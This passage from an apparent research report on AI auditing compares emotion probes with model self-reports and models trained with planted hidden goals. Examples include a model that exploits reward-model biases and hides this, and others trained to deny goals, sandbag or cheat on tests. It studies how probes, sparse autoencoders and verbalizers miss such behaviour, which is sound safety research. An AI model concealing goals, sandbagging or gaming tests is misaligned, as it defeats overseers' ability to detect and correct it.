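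The ratings were still related to the question's own effect on the model. For wellbeing, the association between rating and probe was 0.33 when the probe was read after the happiness question, but only 0.07 after the question about length. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response raised the association with the earlier state by at most 0.05, so it didn't solve the problem either.

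Over a whole conversation, the ratings and probe readings often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and tenth turns, ratings of wellbeing rose by an average of 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe's reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings of interest and focus also rose while the corresponding probe readings fell.

#### Ratings follow the wrong probes

The discriminant test measures whether each rating, such as happiness, follows its own probe more closely than the other three. Martorell and Bianchi ran it on the readings taken after the question, where the association was strongest. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases, while picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the focus rating was associated with the wellbeing probe at 0.67, the interest probe at 0.43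 and the focus probe at only 0.03.

Their results can be set beside the invented audit.

| Comparison | Invented audit | Eight open models, after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different methods | 0.45 | 0.11 (median) |
| Different concepts, different methods | 0.40 | 0.13 (median, ignoring sign) |
| Different concepts, same method | 0.60 | 0.23 for ratings, 0.02 for probes (means) |

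The second row makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because ignoring the sign turns negative associations into positive ones. Martorell and Bianchi allowed for this by ignoring the sign in every cell and randomly shuffling which probe counted as a rating's own. Ratings were associated slightly more strongly with their own probes than with the shuffled ones (p = 0.013), but no single concept passed the test.

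The last row suggests that the overlap between concepts comes mainly from the ratings. On average, the probes were not strongly correlated with one another, as they would have been if they had all measured a general good mood. Ratings of happiness and focus correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.16 for the matching probes. The models may have been partly rating their general impression of the conversation, whichever state the question named. Similarity between the probe directions explained at most 11 percent of the variation in how strongly ratings were associated with other concepts' probes.

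The probes did much better when compared with themselves. The researchers correlated each probe's score at the first token of a response with its average over the rest of that response. In 23 of the 32 cases, the first-token score correlated most strongly with the same probe's average. The median correlation was only 0.37, compared with 0.14 between different probes. The two readings cover slightly different moments, so the correlation doesn't measure reliability alone, but it suggests that a single-token reading is noisy. That noise may explain some of the weak agreement with the ratings.

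The one exception was the interest rating in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After the question, its association with the interest probe was 0.88, and its association with each of the other probes was no more than about 0.04. Some models can apparently report some states well, but even here the association with the state before the question was only 0.11.

To support a claim about the model itself, its self-ratings must also differ from its ratings of others. The researchers asked each model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed. The self-ratings were associated with these user ratings at 0.27 to 0.38, and with third-person ratings of "the assistant" at 0.31 to 0.44. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user. Emotion probes can respond to any character in a text, and these self-ratings seem to have a similar weakness.

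Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, and their ratings of different concepts were less alike. But within the LLaMA and Gemma families, larger models' ratings were not more strongly associated with the state before the question or more specific to the right probe.

#### The steering result

Steering provides the best evidence for the self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi added each probe's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, and asked the model for a rating. In 25 of the 32 cases, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction, and in two it moved the other way. The average change between negative and positive steering was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for each of the other concepts. The text alone can't explain the ratings, because the conversation was identical in each comparison.

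A control with random directions weakens this somewhat. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the correct probe direction moved the rating more than any of 20 random directions did for three of the four concepts. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it did so only for wellbeing. For the other three concepts in that model (interest, focus and impulsivity), at least 11 of the 20 random directions moved the rating more than the correct probe direction did.

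The effect of steering on the ratings also depends on its timing. When the researchers steered the 3-billion-parameter model only during the response before the question, the probe scores for that response moved by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but the rating hardly changed. Steering from the question onwards produced 68 to 104 percent of the full effect. Focus was a partial exception, because steering the whole conversation before the question produced 29 percent of the effect. So the ratings depend on something inside the model, but mostly on its state while it answers.

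This is a serious problem for the expense audit because the team wants to know what the model was doing when it handled the receipts, and a question asked afterwards may create a new state that agrees with the answer. The self-report could then agree well with a probe read at the answer even if neither reflects the original decision. The team should instead compare the self-report with activations from that decision, and ask an unrelated question in a separate copy to see how much any question changes the probe scores.

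#### Limits of the study

The conversations were short, in English, and held with a simulated user. Each concept had only one wording, and the models answered without reasoning first. The researchers also compressed the models to 4-bit precision to save computing power, which could have affected both measures. They tested no model above 27 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

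The probes may capture the emotion a response expresses and not a separate internal state. Martorell and Bianchi reply that a self-report that doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure of its internal state. That seems fair for wellbeing, though a person can write a cheerful email while feeling miserable. The more favourable figure, 13.6 percent, could also overstate how much the rating reflects an emotion-like state. The token read after the question is the one from which the model produces its rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to write.

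In March, Martorell and Bianchi used the steering result to confirm that self-reports depend on the states they describe. In the revision, they advise against using a self-report to measure an earlier state unless someone has shown that it tracks that state, though the steering result still shows that ratings respond to internal changes. The adjustment for drift does not fully explain the weaker association, since without the adjustment 7 of the 32 associations were significantly positive and 11 were significantly negative.

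### Which of Anthropic's comparisons uses a self-report

Anthropic has published two easily confused comparisons of emotion probes with what its models write. In the one for Mythos Preview, the model answered questions about itself, and a judge rather than the model rated the emotion expressed in the answers. Those ratings correlated with the probe scores at 0.18 to 0.46.

The difference matters because a model can report a feeling without expressing it. When asked about its uncertain nature, Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was not exactly distress. The judge gave the answer 1.2 out of 10 for expressing negative emotion, while the probes for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their average. Anthropic found that such disagreements were concentrated in answers that described an emotion without expressing it. A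 self-rating might have agreed with either the probes or the judge.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, uses a true self-report. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about aspects of its situation, asked it to rate its sentiment towards each one, and correlated those ratings with 57 emotion probes. The strongest positive correlation was 0.40, for "refreshed", while the correlation for "exasperated" was −0.37. The figures for other Claude models were similar.

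| Comparison | What the probe is compared with | Where the probe is read | Result | True self-report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | A judge's score for emotion in the answer | Just before the answer | r = 0.18 to 0.46 | No |
| Mythos 5 | The model's rating of its own sentiment | As the rating begins | Strongest correlations 0.40 and −0.37 | Yes |
| Eight open models | The model's rating of a named state | Before the question | 2.0% of variance in the significant cases | Yes |
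| Eight open models | The model's rating of a named state | As the rating begins | 13.6% of variance in the significant cases | Yes |

The signs of the Mythos 5 correlations make sense, since positive emotions went with higher ratings and negative ones with lower ratings. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16 percent of the variance, which is close to the 13.6 percent for the open models, although the two studies calculated their figures differently. Both figures are modest, and the one for Mythos 5 is the highest of 57 probes, so a typical probe must have done worse.

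Anthropic read its probes on the turn where the model gave its rating, which is where the open models' ratings looked best and where a probe may partly detect the coming answer. Anthropic did not report the same correlation for activations from before the rating question, so the Mythos 5 result doesn't show whether the rating reflected an earlier state. The emotion probes also became more positive when Anthropic added a sentence saying that the questions came from its model welfare team. Anthropic did not report whether this sentence changed the self-ratings.

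Anthropic also looked at the interviews in which self-ratings and probes differed most. It found no clear pattern and no sign that the model was suppressing an internal state, but said it could not be confident without better understanding how the two measures are related.

Neither comparison tests whether self-reports distinguish one emotion from another. Mythos 5 gave a single rating of overall sentiment, and a general sense of good or bad would be enough to produce a positive correlation with "refreshed" and a negative one with "exasperated". To test this, Anthropic would need separate ratings for at least two pleasant states, such as calm and excitement. If the calm rating followed the calm probe more closely than the excitement probe, using activations from before the question, the agreement would be much better evidence for calm in particular.

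## Measuring shared errors on models with planted goals

Nobody knows an ordinary model's goals for certain, so nobody can count how often two readings of them are wrong together. Researchers can count these shared errors in a test model by planting a goal, which means deliberately training it into the model, and then checking which readings find it.

### The joint-error table

Suppose the audit team wants to know how far to trust a grader probe and a verbalizer when both indicate that a model wants high scores. The team trains 40 models to pursue high scores and 40 clean models without that goal. The clean models should go through similar training on similar subjects, including texts about grading. Otherwise the probe and verbalizer may only be detecting fine-tuning or exposure to texts about grading.

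All 80 models then do the same tasks. Some of these should look like tests, as the expense audit does, because such tasks are the most likely to cause false alarms. One person runs the probe and another judges the verbalizer's text. Neither knows which models have the goal or what the other reading showed, and both set their thresholds in advance on other models. The team records both verdicts for each model. These results are invented:

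| | Both positive | Probe only | Verbalizer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 models with the goal | 22 (joint hits) | 6 | 6 | 6 (joint misses) |
| 40 clean models | 3 (joint false alarms) | 1 | 1 | 35 |

Each reading gives a false alarm on 4 of the 40 clean models, or 10 percent. If the errors were conditionally independent, we would expect 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4 joint false alarms, but the team found 3. The correlation between the errors is

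r = (0.075 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.72

Here 0.075 is the share of clean models on which both readings gave a false alarm, and 0.1 × 0.9 is the variance of each reading's errors. When one reading gives a false alarm, the other does too in three cases out of four, so the second reading offers little protection against false alarms. This overlap is unlikely to be chance, because if the two sets of four false alarms were unrelated, three or more would coincide in only about one in 630 experiments.

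The misses are less closely related. Each reading misses the goal in 12 of 40 models, so we would expect 3.6 joint misses if the misses were independent. The team found 6, which gives a correlation of 0.29. The two rows should stay separate because joint false alarms matter when the readings agree that a goal is present, and joint misses matter when they agree that it is absent.

If the team adds a self-report, it should record all three verdicts for each model, because counts for each pair of readings don't determine how often all three are wrong at once.

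### How much 40 models can show

Suppose the team had found no joint false alarms. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 40 clean models, that is 7.5 percent. At that rate, 40 clean models would still produce no joint false alarms about 4 percent of the time.

A count of zero is therefore consistent with independence, which predicts a rate of 1 percent, but also with rates several times higher. The team would need about 300 clean models to bring the limit down to 1 percent. With 40, they could detect a very strong dependence but could not rule out a moderate one.

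Published audits have used far fewer clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two clean models. The detections are encouraging, but with only two clean models, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 78 percent.

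The models also have to differ from one another. If the 40 models shared only ten planted goals, each trained in four ways, a reading that missed a goal in one model would probably miss it in the other three, and the effective sample size would be closer to ten. Running more transcripts through each model doesn't solve this problem.

For a joint-error table, the team should also test each probe on models that were not in its training data, not just on new transcripts from the same models. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes to tell which secret word each of 20 models was hiding. The probes were almost perfect, but the same models appeared in the training and test data, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned to recognise the models rather than the words.

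### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known model with a planted goal comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. It is the test model in which verbalizers mentioned reward models at one layer but not at a later one. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the training text included synthetic documents about an invented academic paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, supervised training and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

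The held-out preferences help distinguish a goal from a collection of habits. A model whose goal was to please reward models would act on these preferences too, but one that had only learned 47 habits would have no reason to. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and found that the copy exploited preferences held out of its training.

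The goal also involves concealment. One listed preference was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may have affected a model's behaviour. A model whose goal is high scores therefore has a reason to deny that goal, so self-reports will tend to fail on this one in particular. After extra training against confessing, the copy almost never admitted its objective, even when the automated questioner already had that information.

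Marks and colleagues gave the original model to four teams who did not know its goal, and three of them found it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task in earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". The teams' result is good evidence that people can find a planted goal when they can search the documents used to plant it, but weaker evidence that anyone could have read the goal from the activations alone. Anthropic points out that a goal that arises by accident may have little or no specific data behind it.

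### Why the SAE's training data mattered

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore built an AI agent to play it, which they describe in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis.

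Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Since pooling helped, the runs' errors must have been at least partly independent. Both figures may overstate how well the agent would do on other models, because Bricken and colleagues also used this game to develop it.

The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the planted model, but they failed with one trained on text that didn't include the planted documents. An SAE can learn only a limited number of features, and it tends to learn features for things that recur in its training text. Ordinary text rarely mentions biases in reward models, while the planted documents described them repeatedly.

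The labels probably mattered too. If a feature's top texts include the planted documents, the labelling model summarises a description of the goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that an SAE of this kind is essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating data. If an auditor finds the goal by searching the training data and again in a feature label, both findings may come from the same documents.

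A result from the copied model complicates this account. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents. They examined the 20 features most active at the token marking the start of the assistant's turn. One of these also activated on the planted documents and wherever the model exploited any of several unrelated preferences, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote.

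So a generic SAE can have a feature connected to the common cause. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. A label based on ordinary text would probably have mentioned chemistry and not reward models, missing what made the feature informative. The researchers are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

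### The verbalizer audit

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a verbalizer. They trained the verbalizer and an SAE on generic text only, at the same layer just before the model's midpoint. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Depending on the set-up, the auditor could talk to the model, use the verbalizer or the SAE, and search some or all of the training data. It had to report the root cause of the model's behaviour and as many quirks as it could find.

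Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A list of quirks was not enough to win; a report had to establish that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus 4.6's grades matched theirs, so its agreement on those reports is not an independent measure of its accuracy. The researchers had also widened the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. Because of this change and the new auditor, the results aren't comparable with the earlier 13 percent.

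Without any training data, the auditor found the root cause 12 to 15 percent of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. The verbalizer clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in most runs.

The verbalizer also raised the success rate when auditors could search all the training data. It made no difference when they could search only the pretraining text, because they found the planted documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Auditors with only the pretraining text did better than those with all the data, who mostly searched the later training stages, where they expected the problem to be. The SAE did not reliably help in any set-up.

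The SAE evidence that auditors cited was about single quirks. For example, they found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. One would expect this from generic training text, which contains many chocolate recipes and very little about reward models. A verbalizer isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, so it can combine familiar words into a description such as "known reward model biases", and it often did so at the start of the assistant's turn. It helped auditors connect the quirks they had found but did not help them find many more.

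The verbalizer also had the advantage of starting from the audited model's own weights. Its training text did not include the planted documents, but the audited model had already learned from them. On some prompts, the verbalizer named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training the verbalizer brought out knowledge the audited model already had.

The knowledge of the biases in the verbalizer's output may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights, as it did when other verbalizers reproduced invented biographies they had learned. The weights can't be the whole explanation, because the later-layer verbalizers, whose output never mentioned reward models, had presumably inherited the same knowledge. Either source would show that the audited model had learned about the biases, which a winning report had to establish, but not that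 it was using that knowledge when it added chocolate to a recipe.

A team could test this by running the planted model's verbalizer on activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5. Any mention of reward-model biases would then probably be a false alarm. The team could also train a verbalizer from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and run it on the planted model. This seems feasible because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizers transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully.

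Fitting a reader more closely to the audited model can also make the reader less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on these copies. An oracle trained on activations from the unmodified model named the word 94 percent of the time. The rate fell to 71 percent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and to 35 percent for those trained on a model with the same secret word.

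A probe could still identify the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them even though it didn't appear in their answers. The oracles may have learned to ignore something that was present in every training activation, although the experiment doesn't establish this. The differences were smaller for models that had also learned to refuse requests for the secret. In a joint-error table, a failing oracle would produce misses that the probe did not share.

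### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

A joint-error table needs data from more than one planted goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, which range from flattering every user to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

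Sheshadri and colleagues report that concealment training made models confess far less often. Without it, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 percent of prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51 percent. With the stronger concealment method, the rates were about 1 and 2 percent. A plain self-report would therefore miss nearly all of these behaviours.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made at most ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 percent. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and activation oracles helped mainly on the easier models.

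Individual cases are more informative about shared errors. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. In a version trained on documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found this with chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internals helped.

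The SAE and the oracle likely both missed the behaviour because they read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably gave little sign that the user was an Anthropic researcher. If the behaviour never became active, there was little for either method to detect. A tool that had the model write the user's messages did far better, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

AuditBench can't supply the joint-error table as it stands. Its main experiment has no clean models, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Its success rate also depends on how well the agent interprets a tool's output. In one case, an SAE tool listed features for the input format of programming problems, which were directly relevant to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent didn't make the connection. The success rate would count this as a miss for the SAE.

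In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compare a probe and a self-report more directly. They studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so the same denial was a lie from one model and honest from another. Their probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, which makes it more complex than a linear probe.

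For the self-report, the researchers appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much more probability the model gave to an admission than to a denial. This measure can be informative even when the model answers with a denial. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the self-report.

Those figures are close, but they don't measure whether the two readings fail on the same denials. Both could score about 0.91 while sharing all of their errors or almost none. The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may have removed ambiguous cases that both readings would have gotten wrong.

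Neither the two benchmarks nor the audits of the reward-model exploiter report joint error counts in their main results. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored both readings on the same kinds of denials, so counting joint errors would take little new work. Until someone counts them, there is no published correlation for probes, feature labels and self-explanations to compare with the 0.72 in the example.

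### How closely planted goals resemble natural ones

A joint-error table is reliable only if the planted models really have the goal. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of openly available test models and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the behaviour came from an internalised belief rather than a conditioned response. They suggest that the frequent use of Llama 3.3 70B, which has limited ability to introspect, may be part of the reason. If a model has only learned a conditioned response, a reading that finds no goal is correct, but the table would count it as a miss.

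This may have happened with one of the eight Qwen models, which was meant to underperform deliberately at mathematics. The probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it out of context. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. They also compared the probe with activation oracles. That comparison is useful for understanding one model, but a team filling in a joint-error table can't use agreement between two readings to overrule the known answer, because the table is supposed to test that agreement.

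Goals can also depend on the situation. Another of the eight models steered customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only when its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer. On the enterprise tier, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2 percent of its honest ones. On the free tier, it flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. In an audit of the free tier alone, the probe and the self-report could agree because neither reveals the goal. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also cites evidence that self-reports are much weaker when a behaviour depends on a narrow trigger.

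Most of these test models learned to conceal something, which gives a deception probe something to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a planted "liar" with a planted "fanatic". In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the liar 96 percent of the time, an honest model 33 percent and the fanatic only 21 percent. If a model sincerely approves of its aim, asking it whether it is being deceptive would probably fail too. The probe and the self-report could then both miss the goal, and tests on models with concealed goals would never reveal this shared error.

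How a goal is planted affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed more diffusely. Across all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 percent of runs for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Joint misses could vary just as much, and nobody knows which combination is most like ordinary training. A table based on planted goals probably underestimates how often readings would jointly miss a goal that arose naturally.

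The false-alarm row may carry over better, because it comes from clean models and so doesn't depend on realistic planting. It is hard to be sure those models are clean, though. Ordinary training could already have given a model some interest in high scores, so an apparent joint false alarm might be a joint hit. The audit team could repeat the count with an arbitrary goal that no ordinary model would have, such as promoting Bird Labs. But there is no reason to expect a probe for Bird Labs to respond to an expense task that looks like a test, so its false alarms would be a poor guide to those of the grader probe.

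## Calculating how far agreement should raise confidence

A joint-error table shows how often readings are right or wrong together. To estimate how likely it is that this particular model has the goal, the audit team also needs to know how common the goal is among models. If very few models have the goal of getting high scores, most detections of that goal will be false even when the readings are fairly accurate.

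Bayes' theorem combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose 5 percent of models like this one have high scores as a goal. A grader probe, an SAE feature and a verbalizer each detect the goal in 80 percent of the models that have it, and each gives a false alarm in 10 percent of those that don't. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with measured ones. The 5 percent has to come from something other than the three readings, such as experience with similar models, or the team would count the same evidence twice.

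### One positive reading, then three

The odds before any reading are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. A positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the odds become 8/19, or about 0.42. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30 percent.

The figure is lower than many people would expect from a reading that is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, because few models have the goal. Of 1,000 models, 50 have the goal, and 40 of those give a positive reading. Of the 950 that don't have it, 95 also give a positive reading. That makes 135 positive readings, of which 40, or about 30 percent, are correct.

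If the readings' errors are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two positive readings have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 = 64, which gives odds of 64/19 and a probability of 77 percent. Three have a combined ratio of 512, which gives odds of about 27 and a probability of 96 percent. People who find three agreeing methods convincing have roughly this calculation in mind.

### When the false alarms are shared

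Now suppose that in 5 percent of goal-free cases, something makes all three readings wrong at once. For example, the task may look so much like a test that each of them responds to the resemblance. Each reading's total false-alarm rate is still 10 percent, so the rate e at which it gives false alarms for its own reasons, in the other 95 percent of cases, has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95e = 0.10, which gives e ≈ 0.053.

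The probability that all three give a false alarm is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

The shared source raises the probability of a joint false alarm from 0.1³ = 0.001 to 0.0501, a factor of about 50. The probability that all three readings detect a real goal is still 0.8³ = 0.512. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 512 to 0.512/0.0501 ≈ 10.2, the odds become 10.2/19 ≈ 0.54, and the probability is 35 percent. That is only 5 points more than one positive reading gives. Testing each reading separately would not reveal the problem, because the individual error rates have not changed.

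Adding more readings with the same weakness can't fix this. The probability that all of them give a false alarm never drops below 0.05, and the probability that all of them detect a real goal can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20. If the team starts from 5 percent, unanimous agreement can raise the probability to at most 20/39, or 51 percent. To reach 95 percent with a likelihood ratio of 20, the team would have to start from about 49 percent.

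Even a small shared error rate makes a large difference:

| Goal-free cases in which all readings are wrong together | Likelihood ratio for three positives | Probability of the goal | Highest possible probability with any number of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 96% | No limit below 100% |
| 0.1% | 260 | 93% | 98% |
| 1% | 48 | 71% | 84% |
| 5% | 10 | 35% | 51% |
| 10% | 5 | 21% | 34% |

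If a team finds no joint false alarms in 40 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 7.5 percent, which would limit the likelihood ratio to about 13.

In the 5 percent case, each positive after the second lowers the probability that the model has the goal. The probability is 39 percent after two positives, 35 after three, 30 after four and 26 after five, which is lower than after one. This happens because the shared source of error always triggers all five readings, whereas at least one of them would miss a real goal about two thirds of the time. Complete agreement therefore suggests the shared error more than the goal.

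This decline depends on the assumption that the readings detect real goals independently. If obvious goals tend to trigger all the readings and subtle goals tend to trigger none, complete agreement remains likely when the goal is present. The likelihood ratio could then rise to at most 0.8/0.05 = 16, because the readings can't all detect the goal together more often than any one of them does.

The limit applies only to unanimous results. In this simple model, two positives and a negative would give 73 percent, because the shared source never triggers just two readings. A real shared error would probably fail to trigger one of the readings sometimes, so that figure is unreliable.

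### Three negative readings

Safety reports often rely on the opposite result, in which several methods detect no harmful goal. A negative reading occurs in 20 percent of models with the goal and 90 percent of models without it, so its likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. One negative reading lowers the probability that the model has the goal from 5 to 1.2 percent. Three independent negative readings have a combined ratio of 0.22³ ≈ 0.011 and lower the probability from 5 to about 0.06 percent.

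Suppose instead that in 10 percent of models with the goal, all three readings miss it for the same reason. Perhaps the goal never became active during the tasks the team chose. Each reading's total miss rate is still 20 percent, so its separate miss rate m satisfies 0.10 + 0.90m = 0.20, which gives m ≈ 0.11. The steps are then:

- all three miss a real goal: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101
- all three are negative without the goal: 0.9³ = 0.729
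- likelihood ratio: 0.101/0.729 ≈ 0.139
- odds: 0.139/19 ≈ 0.0073, or a probability of about 0.7 percent

The last step assumes that false alarms are independent, but allowing for the 5 percent of shared false alarms still gives about 0.7 percent.

Both 0.06 and 0.7 percent are low, but they differ by a factor of more than 12. Out of 10,000 models, 500 would have the goal. Of those, 4 would pass all three checks if misses were independent, and about 51 would with the shared miss rate. If the goal could lead to serious damage, a developer might reasonably release a model when misses are independent but not when they share that miss rate.

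The first negative reading also lowers the probability the most, from 5 to 1.2 percent, and the next two lower it only to 0.7 percent. With a shared miss rate of 10 percent, the likelihood ratio can't go below 0.1, so no number of negative readings can bring the probability below about 0.5 percent.

The shared miss rate is also the harder of the two to measure, because planted goals are probably easier to find than natural ones. If the readings shared all their misses, three negatives would leave the probability at 1.4 percent. The calculation covers only one goal. Three negative readings for score-seeking are hardly any evidence about whether a model secretly favours its developer, so a claim that a model has no harmful goals needs a separate calculation for each kind of goal the team is worried about.

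### Two readings with a covariance term

The shared-source model assumes that errors are shared completely or not at all. A more general formula for two readings needs only their covariance, which measures how far their joint rate exceeds what independence would predict. Let s₁ and s₂ be the rates at which the readings detect the goal, and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates. Let c be the covariance among models with the goal and k the covariance among models without it. Then:

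- likelihood ratio for two positives = (s₁s₂ + c) / (f₁f₂ + k)
- likelihood ratio for two negatives = ((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + c) / ((1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + k)

If c and k are both zero, these reduce to the formulas for independent readings. When both readings have a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, k can't exceed 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, the value it takes when the false alarms always coincide.

In the worked case, with c = 0, the probability after two positives falls quickly as k rises. It is 77 percent at k = 0 and 63 percent at k = 0.01, where the correlation between the false alarms is only 0.11. The 5 percent shared source makes k about 0.043, which gives the 39 percent already calculated. Once k reaches 0.07, the second positive no longer raises the probability.

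The invented joint-error table for a probe and a verbalizer gives c = 0.06 and k = 0.065, with detection rates of 70 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.55/0.075 ≈ 7.3 for two positives, compared with 7 for one, so the second positive raises the probability only from 27 to 28 percent. Had the team assumed independence, it would have calculated 72 percent.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

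Planting goals in models takes a lot of resources, so it would be useful to estimate error rates from ordinary models whose goals nobody knows. Medical researchers have a similar problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common.

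The method works because there are as many independent measurements as unknowns. Each person can test positive on both tests, negative on both, or positive on only the first or only the second. The shares of people with these four results add up to 1, so each population gives three independent numbers, and two populations give six. The six unknowns are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in that the labels "diseased" and "healthy" are swapped, so researchers also have to assume that the standard test does better than guessing.

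Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had the disease, and that the two tests had false-negative rates of 3.4 and 3.1 percent. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture had found rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent, so the method did well here, although the comparison did not cover false-positive rates.

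The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests' errors are conditionally independent. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example used two skin tests on the arm, which may have related bases. Independence is doubtful for the same reason when a probe and a verbalizer read the same activation.

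The worked case shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the team runs two of its readings on two groups of models, with the goal in 5 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. The readings have the 5 percent shared source of false alarms, but the team uses Hui and Walter's equations, which assume there is none. The results are:

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
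| False-alarm rate | 10% | 3.9% |
| Share of the first group with the goal | 5% | 12.6% |
| Share of the second group with the goal | 50% | 54% |
| Probability of the goal after two positives, first group | 39% | 98% |

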